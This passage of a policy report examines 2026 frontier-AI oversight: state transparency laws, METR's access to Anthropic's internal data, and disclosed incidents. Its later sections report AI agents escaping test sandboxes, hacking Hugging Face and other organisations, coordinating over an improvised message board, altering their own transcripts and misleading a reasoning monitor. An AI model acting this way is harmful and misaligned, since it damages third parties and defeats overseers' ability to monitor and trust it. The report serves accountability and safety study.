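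Federal and European inquiries are harder to follow. On 30 September, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it normally keeps investigations confidential until it sues or settles. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models and to demand information from them under threat of a fine. It doesn't have to announce these demands, so its silence doesn't show whether it has made any.

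The state laws may not last. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. SB 53 also lets California's emergency office accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting system in place of its own, if one is created.

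### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what filings leave out, but they risk retaliation. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This demanding standard should make retaliation riskier for companies.

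The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act, but not when they report to journalists or the public.

If a company announced a training pause for safety reasons but secretly kept training, a member of its risk team could tell the attorney general, because the false announcement may break the ban on misleading statements. An engineer who runs the computing cluster would be more likely to notice, but might not qualify for the same whistleblower protection. California's older whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected crime or other violation to the authorities. Both employees' reports would be exempt from public records law, so the public might hear nothing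 unless the attorney general acted. From January 2027, California must also publish anonymised totals of these reports.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on the investigation and quarterly reports to directors. California's SB 53 already has all of these features, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as ways the Illinois law goes beyond California's approach. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Since August 2026, a general EU directive on whistleblowers has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public.

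### Do these laws reward careful drafting?

Critics object that punishing companies for breaking their own promises encourages them to promise less. Suppose one company promises not to use a model internally until its monitoring catches 95% of simulated attacks, then starts using it when the monitoring catches only 93%. Another company promises "appropriate monitoring", and its monitoring catches 60%. Only the first company has clearly broken its framework, although its monitoring catches far more attacks.

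In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay presenting the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded this way. Gallagher says that the Frontier Compliance Framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53 defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that the detailed commitments are in the separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which isn't legally binding.

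This is a serious weakness, but the separation matters less than Gallagher suggests. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework. The voluntary policy isn't entirely outside the law either, because falsely claiming to follow it could count as a misleading statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk.

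Strict promises can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. A large fine for breaking the policy would have increased the pressure.

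California's legislators presented SB 53 mainly as a law about information. They wrote in their findings that companies had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They wanted more transparency, and accepted that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites, thinks it is a strength that the law doesn't prescribe standards, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to know which are best. A fixed list of tests written in 2023 would indeed be nearly useless now.

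New York and Illinois have tried to make it harder for companies to write vague safety frameworks. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, while California only requires a description of how the company "approaches" each one. New York's new office can also add rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a shift from making companies document their safety procedures to making them show that the procedures work.

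An audit would help in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where an independent auditor could have ruled on the clause and examined the monitoring, but it would do little about a framework that promises almost nothing. Gallagher, who expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, would prefer that an independent body write the standards, as in financial accounting. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed a version of this, in which governments set the goals and licensed private organisations compete to find ways to meet them. No such organisation exists yet, so when the Illinois audits begin in 2028, auditors will check companies largely against rules the companies wrote themselves.

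## What can evaluators confirm with access to a company's internal data?

Illinois won't require outside audits until 2028. Until then, evaluators usually see a frontier AI company's internal data only if the company agrees, and the two sides negotiate what the evaluators may look at and publish. METR's reviews of Anthropic are useful examples because METR presents its findings with a description of its access and Anthropic's power to redact.

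### Anthropic's three tiers of access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had admitted METR's team as embedded evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes the three tiers of access Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they can publish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
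| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval but with redactions they can publicly challenge | — |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and talking to Hugging Face.

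METR's six embedded staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. These conversations may matter as much as the laptops, because an outsider often doesn't know which document to ask for.

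Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can remove information in narrowly defined categories. Reports differ on three of these categories. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits to METR, while CNA describes them as subject to redaction. If METR can read the material before it is redacted, it can take it into account without quoting it. This would matter for architecture details, for example, because a new architecture that let a model reason without writing its thoughts in words would make the model much harder to monitor.

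METR can publicly object to a redaction, but it cannot reveal what Anthropic removed. If Anthropic removed an estimate of how often its monitoring misses a dangerous action, METR could say that the estimate was important and that it disagreed with its removal. Readers would know about the dispute, but not whether the monitoring misses one dangerous action in a hundred or one in three.

These terms came out of negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access.

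### What OpenAI and others have agreed to

OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a voluntary White House agreement on independent evaluations. A general promise to admit evaluators does not settle the hardest questions, including who can remove a sentence from the final report.

Companies other than Anthropic have given METR some access. METR (2025) assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 and published a summary. In August 2026, METR reported on how OpenAI's agents behaved during the Hugging Face intrusion.

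Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that began in February 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would start operating outside their developers' control. METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. According to METR's posts, collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about the companies' controls.

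METR gave each company a private report. The company then chose which non-public evidence METR could include in the public report, but had no editorial control. This gave the companies more power than Anthropic has over its embedded evaluators, because they could withhold any piece of non-public evidence. That power seems to have done little damage in the pilot. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, it had left out no redacted information that was important to its conclusions.

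### METR's reviews of Anthropic, October 2025 to May 2026

METR's access to Anthropic's data and Anthropic's control over publication have both varied between reviews.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | What Anthropic kept from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material | Redacted passages of its own report |
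| March 2026 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other non-public evidence | Five passages of its own report |
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research, February report | Additional non-public material | Survey answers and internal test results behind its summary |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research, August report, and the speed of AI progress | Private version of the report, extensive internal data and interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

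The first of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to take autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the redactions affected the argument.

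METR also broadly agreed with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 in March, but warned that the model might have behaved better in some tests because it recognised them as tests. Besides material from Anthropic, METR (2026) had its own measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from its own unpublished evaluations. METR also reviewed a revised version of the report that it received on 3 March.

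The May review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or a less capable model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it was too small, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor. METR had also found in earlier research that people answer such questions inaccurately.

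Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative in its summary of the survey. One answer can matter in a small survey. If 20 people respond, for example, it is 5% of the total. An outsider with only the published summary could hardly have found the mistake, because the summary didn't show that an answer was missing.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May, it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and there had been no public reports of the model automating a key field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the original report. Someone who read only the conclusion that the risk was very low would have missed the fault METR found in Anthropic's reasoning.

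METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR investigated this possibility in its November assessment.

Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review covering the expected changes, but it recommended that readers use the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, even though it relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR didn't review whether Anthropic had good reason to leave that evidence out. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because a company can omit evidence from a report instead of redacting it.

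### The November assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This project was separate from the embedded arrangement and began well before it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text, a much broader right than it has over its embedded evaluators. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether important findings depended on it.

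Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing figures, headcounts, staff surveys and records of how much it spent running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed subjects, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. These details come from METR's own account, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

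METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose about 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models were an important part of this evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. They make a lasting acceleration more plausible, because the public models alone could also fit a single jump, with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. According to thezvi, including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders could not have made this comparison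 without Anthropic's data.

However, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how much harder the index assumes some tasks are than others, because this determines how many points a model gains by solving the harder ones. When METR varied this assumption, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean that progress had barely accelerated, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

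METR's overall judgement also used other evidence, much of it redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had expected no large acceleration, which makes the finding somewhat more credible. It had reasoned that research usually gets harder and depends on more computing power.

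### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026. Brinsa reports METR's subjective estimate as roughly 80%. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

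In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence.

Even if these estimates were accurate, the company could be progressing only twice as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 55 on hands-on work and 45 waiting for experiments. If AI makes the hands-on work 12 times as fast, that work takes about 5 days, and the whole project takes about 50 days instead of 100.

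Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers, not doing research by itself, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithmic improvements over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

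METR said it might be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen recently. It said it might also be overestimating it, because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

Alongside the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated AI research by then.

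In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

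METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. This is a serious criticism even if Anthropic was right about the threshold, because readers of the public version didn't learn how close or uncertain the judgment was. Outsiders can find this kind of omission only by comparing the public and private texts.

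After reading METR's report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have already been crossed, which goes further than METR's formal review. The two don't conflict, because she was describing the situation in November and the review covered models from July.

The public figures don't show whether the true value is above 2. If we treat METR's estimate of 1.9 as the middle of the range and assume the interval is accurate, the chance is about 40%. The answer also depends on the baseline for measuring progress. The current version of the policy uses the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained before AI helped significantly, whereas METR used the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

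Suppose the index rose by an average of 10 points a year in METR's earlier period and now rises by 19. If Anthropic had once sustained 12 points a year without much help from AI, progress is now about 1.6 times as fast as it was then. If AI was already adding 1 of the 10 points, and Anthropic had never sustained more than 9 without it, progress is now about 2.1 times as fast as that 9-point rate. A rise of 19 points a year could therefore be above or below the threshold.

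The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. If AI caused 80% of the 9 extra points, Anthropic would have gained 11.8 points without it, so progress with AI would be only about 1.6 times as fast and would not meet this condition. With the same 80% share, progress would meet it at about 2.7 times its earlier pace, which is within METR's range. METR may have had better reasons for its view in the redacted evidence, but a reader of the public figures can reasonably remain undecided.

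The dispute matters because crossing the threshold triggers Anthropic's conditional commitments, two of which can require it to delay development. Anthropic therefore has a reason to prefer the conclusion that the threshold hasn't been crossed yet, though this doesn't show that its judgement was dishonest.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

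According to Techkoll, the Financial Times reported later in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. That suggests Anthropic took the possibility seriously, but a company can adopt precautions before it decides that it has crossed a threshold. To settle the dispute, Anthropic's analysis would need to include its estimate, its comparison period and the date on which it believes it did or didn't cross the threshold.

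### The argument over redaction

METR said some of the redactions in the November assessment were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. The missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and because publishing what drove the acceleration might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

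This is a good reason to remove a description of a new training method, but a weaker one to remove a number that shows how fast Anthropic is progressing, since a rival can't copy a growth rate. KSL reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Some of those estimates may have revealed how Anthropic achieved the acceleration, but readers can't tell.

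Anthropic usually has both commercial and safety reasons for a redaction, so it is hard to tell which decided a particular case. METR could help by reporting how many redacted items made the risk look higher and how many made it look lower. If most made it look higher, readers would have reason to suspect that Anthropic was protecting its reputation.

A second group of experts could also read METR's full 100-page or so report and say publicly whether they agreed with it. Competitors would learn nothing from this if the readers kept the evidence secret. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions and endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not require Anthropic's consent, but members of Congress would need expert help to interpret the evidence and might leak it.

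### How independent are the evaluators?

SE Gyges, a blogger, objects that METR's staff have social ties to people at Anthropic and depend on the company's goodwill. The field is small. Cotra used to work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. An evaluator could soften a finding to avoid embarrassing a friend or to be invited back.

METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for income. It relies on donations and says it doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments. But AI companies give it free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations and research, so a company could make METR's work much harder by withdrawing that access.

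METR's record is the best available answer to this objection. METR concluded in a May review that an Anthropic report didn't support its own conclusion, which a reviewer seeking goodwill would not choose to publish. Anthropic then gave METR more access, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. The November finding is weaker evidence of independence. It contradicted Anthropic's public report two weeks before the company listed its shares, but investors would not necessarily mind hearing that its products were improving twice as fast.

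Readers can't tell from METR's published criticism what it decided not to investigate, or whether it would be as blunt about something that could cost Anthropic billions of dollars. They would have more reason for confidence if several evaluators with different funders and social circles could examine the same evidence.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six evaluators are enough. He is quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* as expecting them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic has about 5,300 staff, or nearly 900 for each evaluator. Krell still prefers the arrangement to having none, and suggests watching whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

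A small team is better at finding problems than at showing that there are none. One METR researcher found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and security in only three weeks. But if six people find nothing wrong in the parts of the company they had time to examine, the rest may still contain serious problems. METR could partly answer Krell by publishing what it examined and by picking some of the areas to examine at random, so that Anthropic couldn't predict where it would look.

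Reuters also reports that experts are concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. A company could pick the evaluator it expects to be most lenient, or decline to renew access for one it dislikes. Listed companies also choose their financial auditors, but those auditors answer to a regulator and investors can sue them. METR faces neither of these pressures to do its work well, only the risk to its reputation.

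Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners work for the government, can demand records by law and don't need the bank's consent to stay. METR does have one advantage, because it can publish its findings, while US bank examiners generally have to keep theirs confidential.

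### Where METR fits on the assurance scale

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels that help to compare these arrangements. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, examine the company as a whole and depend less on what it tells them. The fourth is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

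METR's May review fits the first level. METR checked part of one report, using that report and additional material from Anthropic. The November assessment was closer to the second level because METR saw data from across Anthropic's research and could question the people who produced it. But the assessment lasted only 11 weeks, Anthropic supplied the records, and METR didn't test the unreleased models. If someone at Anthropic had altered the benchmark scores, METR might not have noticed.

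The embedded arrangement could reach the second level if it works as Anthropic describes. METR's staff can look for documents themselves, talk to employees informally and return to a subject when something changes. That would make a false account harder to maintain, since Anthropic would have to keep its files and what many of its employees say consistent with it.

The arrangement falls well short of the top level. METR's staff work on Anthropic's laptops and systems, so Anthropic could limit what they find or see what they are searching for. Anthropic can also end their access. To rule out serious deception, evaluators would need records that Anthropic couldn't alter, such as tamper-proof logs from its chips. They would also need a right to continued access that didn't depend on Anthropic's consent.

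### Is there anything precise to verify?

Cotra objects that claims about losing control of AI are too vague to audit. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts because there are settled rules for what counts as revenue, but nobody has agreed on what would show that a model is under control, or how much evidence would be enough. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its own procedure and still learn little about the risk of losing control.

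The threshold dispute supports her view. METR had exceptional access and Anthropic had all its own data, but neither could say with confidence whether research had become twice as fast. More access would have helped only partly, because the answer also depends on what "progress" means and which earlier period to compare it with. Anthropic had written that threshold to be usable, and vaguer claims would be even harder to confirm.

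Her argument is less convincing for ordinary facts that support a larger claim, such as whether a survey answer was missing. Checking such facts doesn't require a theory of AI risk, and it improves the evidence for the larger claim, as METR's correction of the survey did.

Cotra wants evaluators to produce new evidence and to be open enough for other scientists to judge it. The November assessment produced an independent estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, but by METR's own account it wasn't that open, because outsiders don't have all the evidence behind the estimate. Anthropic could release its internal models' benchmark results without describing how it built the models, and other researchers could then test whether 1.1, 1.9 or 2.9 fits those results best.

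## How reliable are companies' reports of their own incidents and progress?

Few outsiders get the access that METR has had, so when something goes wrong inside a frontier AI company, or when the company claims AI is taking over its research, the public usually learns only what the company reports. In 2026, four companies reported that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission, mostly during tests of how well the models could hack. Outsiders can compare the dates in these reports and, in the largest case, read a second account.

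### When agents broke in and when the public heard

The table lists the cases by date of intrusion. The dates for Google and Meta come from KTVU. A dash again marks a blank.

| Company and target | Intrusion | Company knew | Disclosure | Who found it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a fourth incident, found after the three below | January | August at the earliest | September | Anthropic |
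| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | — | 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry | — |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | Government told on 10 September | — |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Meta: one company | — | — | 5 August | — |

The delay between an intrusion and its disclosure includes both the time the company takes to discover it and the time it then takes to tell anyone. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Anthropic published quickly, six days after discovery, but the earliest incidents dated from April, so for about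 three months it hadn't noticed that its models were attacking real targets.

For the Google and Medicare cases, only the total delay is clear, not when each company found out. Google's delay was between 110 and 140 days, depending on when in May the intrusions happened, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government. Faster disclosure would fix the problem if Google knew in May and kept quiet until the Wall Street Journal asked. It would not if Google found out only in September, because then its monitoring had missed three intrusions all summer.

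Ranking companies by how quickly they report what they find would also make a company that rarely looks for problems seem better than it is, because it would have little to report and could report it at once.

### When did OpenAI know?

OpenAI's one-day gap between knowing about the incident and disclosing it is the shortest in the table, but it depends on what counts as knowing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, and one using an improvised message board. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion adds that a security alert on 27 June led responders to a hacking test, which the staff on call advised there was no need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI repaired it and resumed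 the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, but staff had seen agents escaping their limits about eight weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these sightings as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. This admission is more credible than most of what companies write about themselves, because it is embarrassing and no outsider had the records to force it.

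Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken two of them. OpenAI might well have found the connection without Hugging Face's announcement, but it would have had no report from the victim to compare with its own.

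### A wider search finds more

The table can include only incidents that somebody noticed. Anthropic had reached two organisations by 30 July, and neither had detected the activity on its systems. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and says the attack prompted it.

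Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, the January incident. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

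Anthropic has rows in the table only because it searched for incidents, and its models would have done the same things if it hadn't. A company with no reported incidents may have safer models or better isolated tests, or it may not have searched for them.

Dividing incidents by transcripts doesn't solve this problem, because the rate depends on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic's first search found one incident per 47,000 runs and its wider search found one per 120 million transcripts, but its models behaved no better in August than in July. The first search covered only runs where the model might have been able to reach the internet, while the wider one added many where it may have had no way to do so.

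The wider search is still somewhat reassuring, because it caught all four known incidents. A search that catches only half of such incidents would have had a 1 in 16 chance of doing that. But Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be easier to miss. Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts adds another risk. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the worst of the four incidents when Anthropic tested it, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the model was in a simulation.

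One company's disclosure can also lead others to look for similar incidents. Meta reported its incident six days after Anthropic's announcement, and both companies' incidents happened in tests involving Irregular, a security firm. The dates don't prove that Meta was responding to Anthropic. But the burst of reports in July and August partly reflects new searches for incidents, so it is poor evidence that agents had suddenly become more dangerous.

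Outsiders find some incidents too. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. In September, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It suspected OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently attribute the attempts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents. That is many more than the table lists, partly because METR also counts cases where agents faked results or acted against their users' intentions without entering anyone else's systems.

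### First accounts that changed

In its July post, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told in the tests that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and Claude had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real.

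In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes editing the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model continued its attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing.

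Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but the first version was more flattering and came out when press interest was highest.

OpenAI also added to its account over time. OpenAI (2026) first announced on 21 July that a combination of models, including an unnamed "pre-release" one, had attacked Hugging Face. A week later, it added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that the unnamed model was a research prototype never meant for release. The August report disclosed that agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials twice in May, in unrelated work. Early reports are necessarily incomplete, and waiting for a full one would have left other companies without a warning. The first count of victims is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the first explanation of motive as a guess.

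### What outsiders added on Hugging Face

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research published an outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

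The outsiders' most important addition was their account of why the agents attacked. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents could already work out the right answers, but believed the scoring system would also check whether they had reached them in the permitted way. The attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring system did not check how answers were reached, so the agents had attacked another company for no benefit. OpenAI agreed on this point in its August post.

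The investigators also checked whether the agents had tampered with the records of their own behaviour. They found altered entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%. The alterations they found were all small tests and easy to spot, but they could have missed better-hidden ones. This matters beyond the one incident because transcripts are the main evidence for nearly everything in both reports.

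The two reports agree on other points. Both attribute most of the attack to OpenAI's internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both also cite impossible tasks as a cause. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI had more direct evidence, since it knew of 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Those made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

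Wijk and colleagues did not audit OpenAI's report. They hadn't seen it before publication, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded checking its claims. It also excluded:

- the escapes during training in May
- the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether the agents used the same message board to attack anyone else
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were any good

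The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing it too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises how short a period OpenAI asked the outsiders to examine. Readers of the version posted on LessWrong also criticised the limits, and one thought the method would fail badly against AI that was seriously trying to deceive its investigators. Another noted that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its first data proved inadequate. Time on site grew from a planned two days to six, and the number of transcripts from about 285 to 1,300. The extra time and data suggest that OpenAI wanted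 a sound answer to the questions it had agreed to, but they don't make up for the questions it left out.

The excluded subjects include some of OpenAI's most reassuring claims. For example, OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of such behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, it was tested on the same incident that was used to improve it, and it may do worse on the next one.

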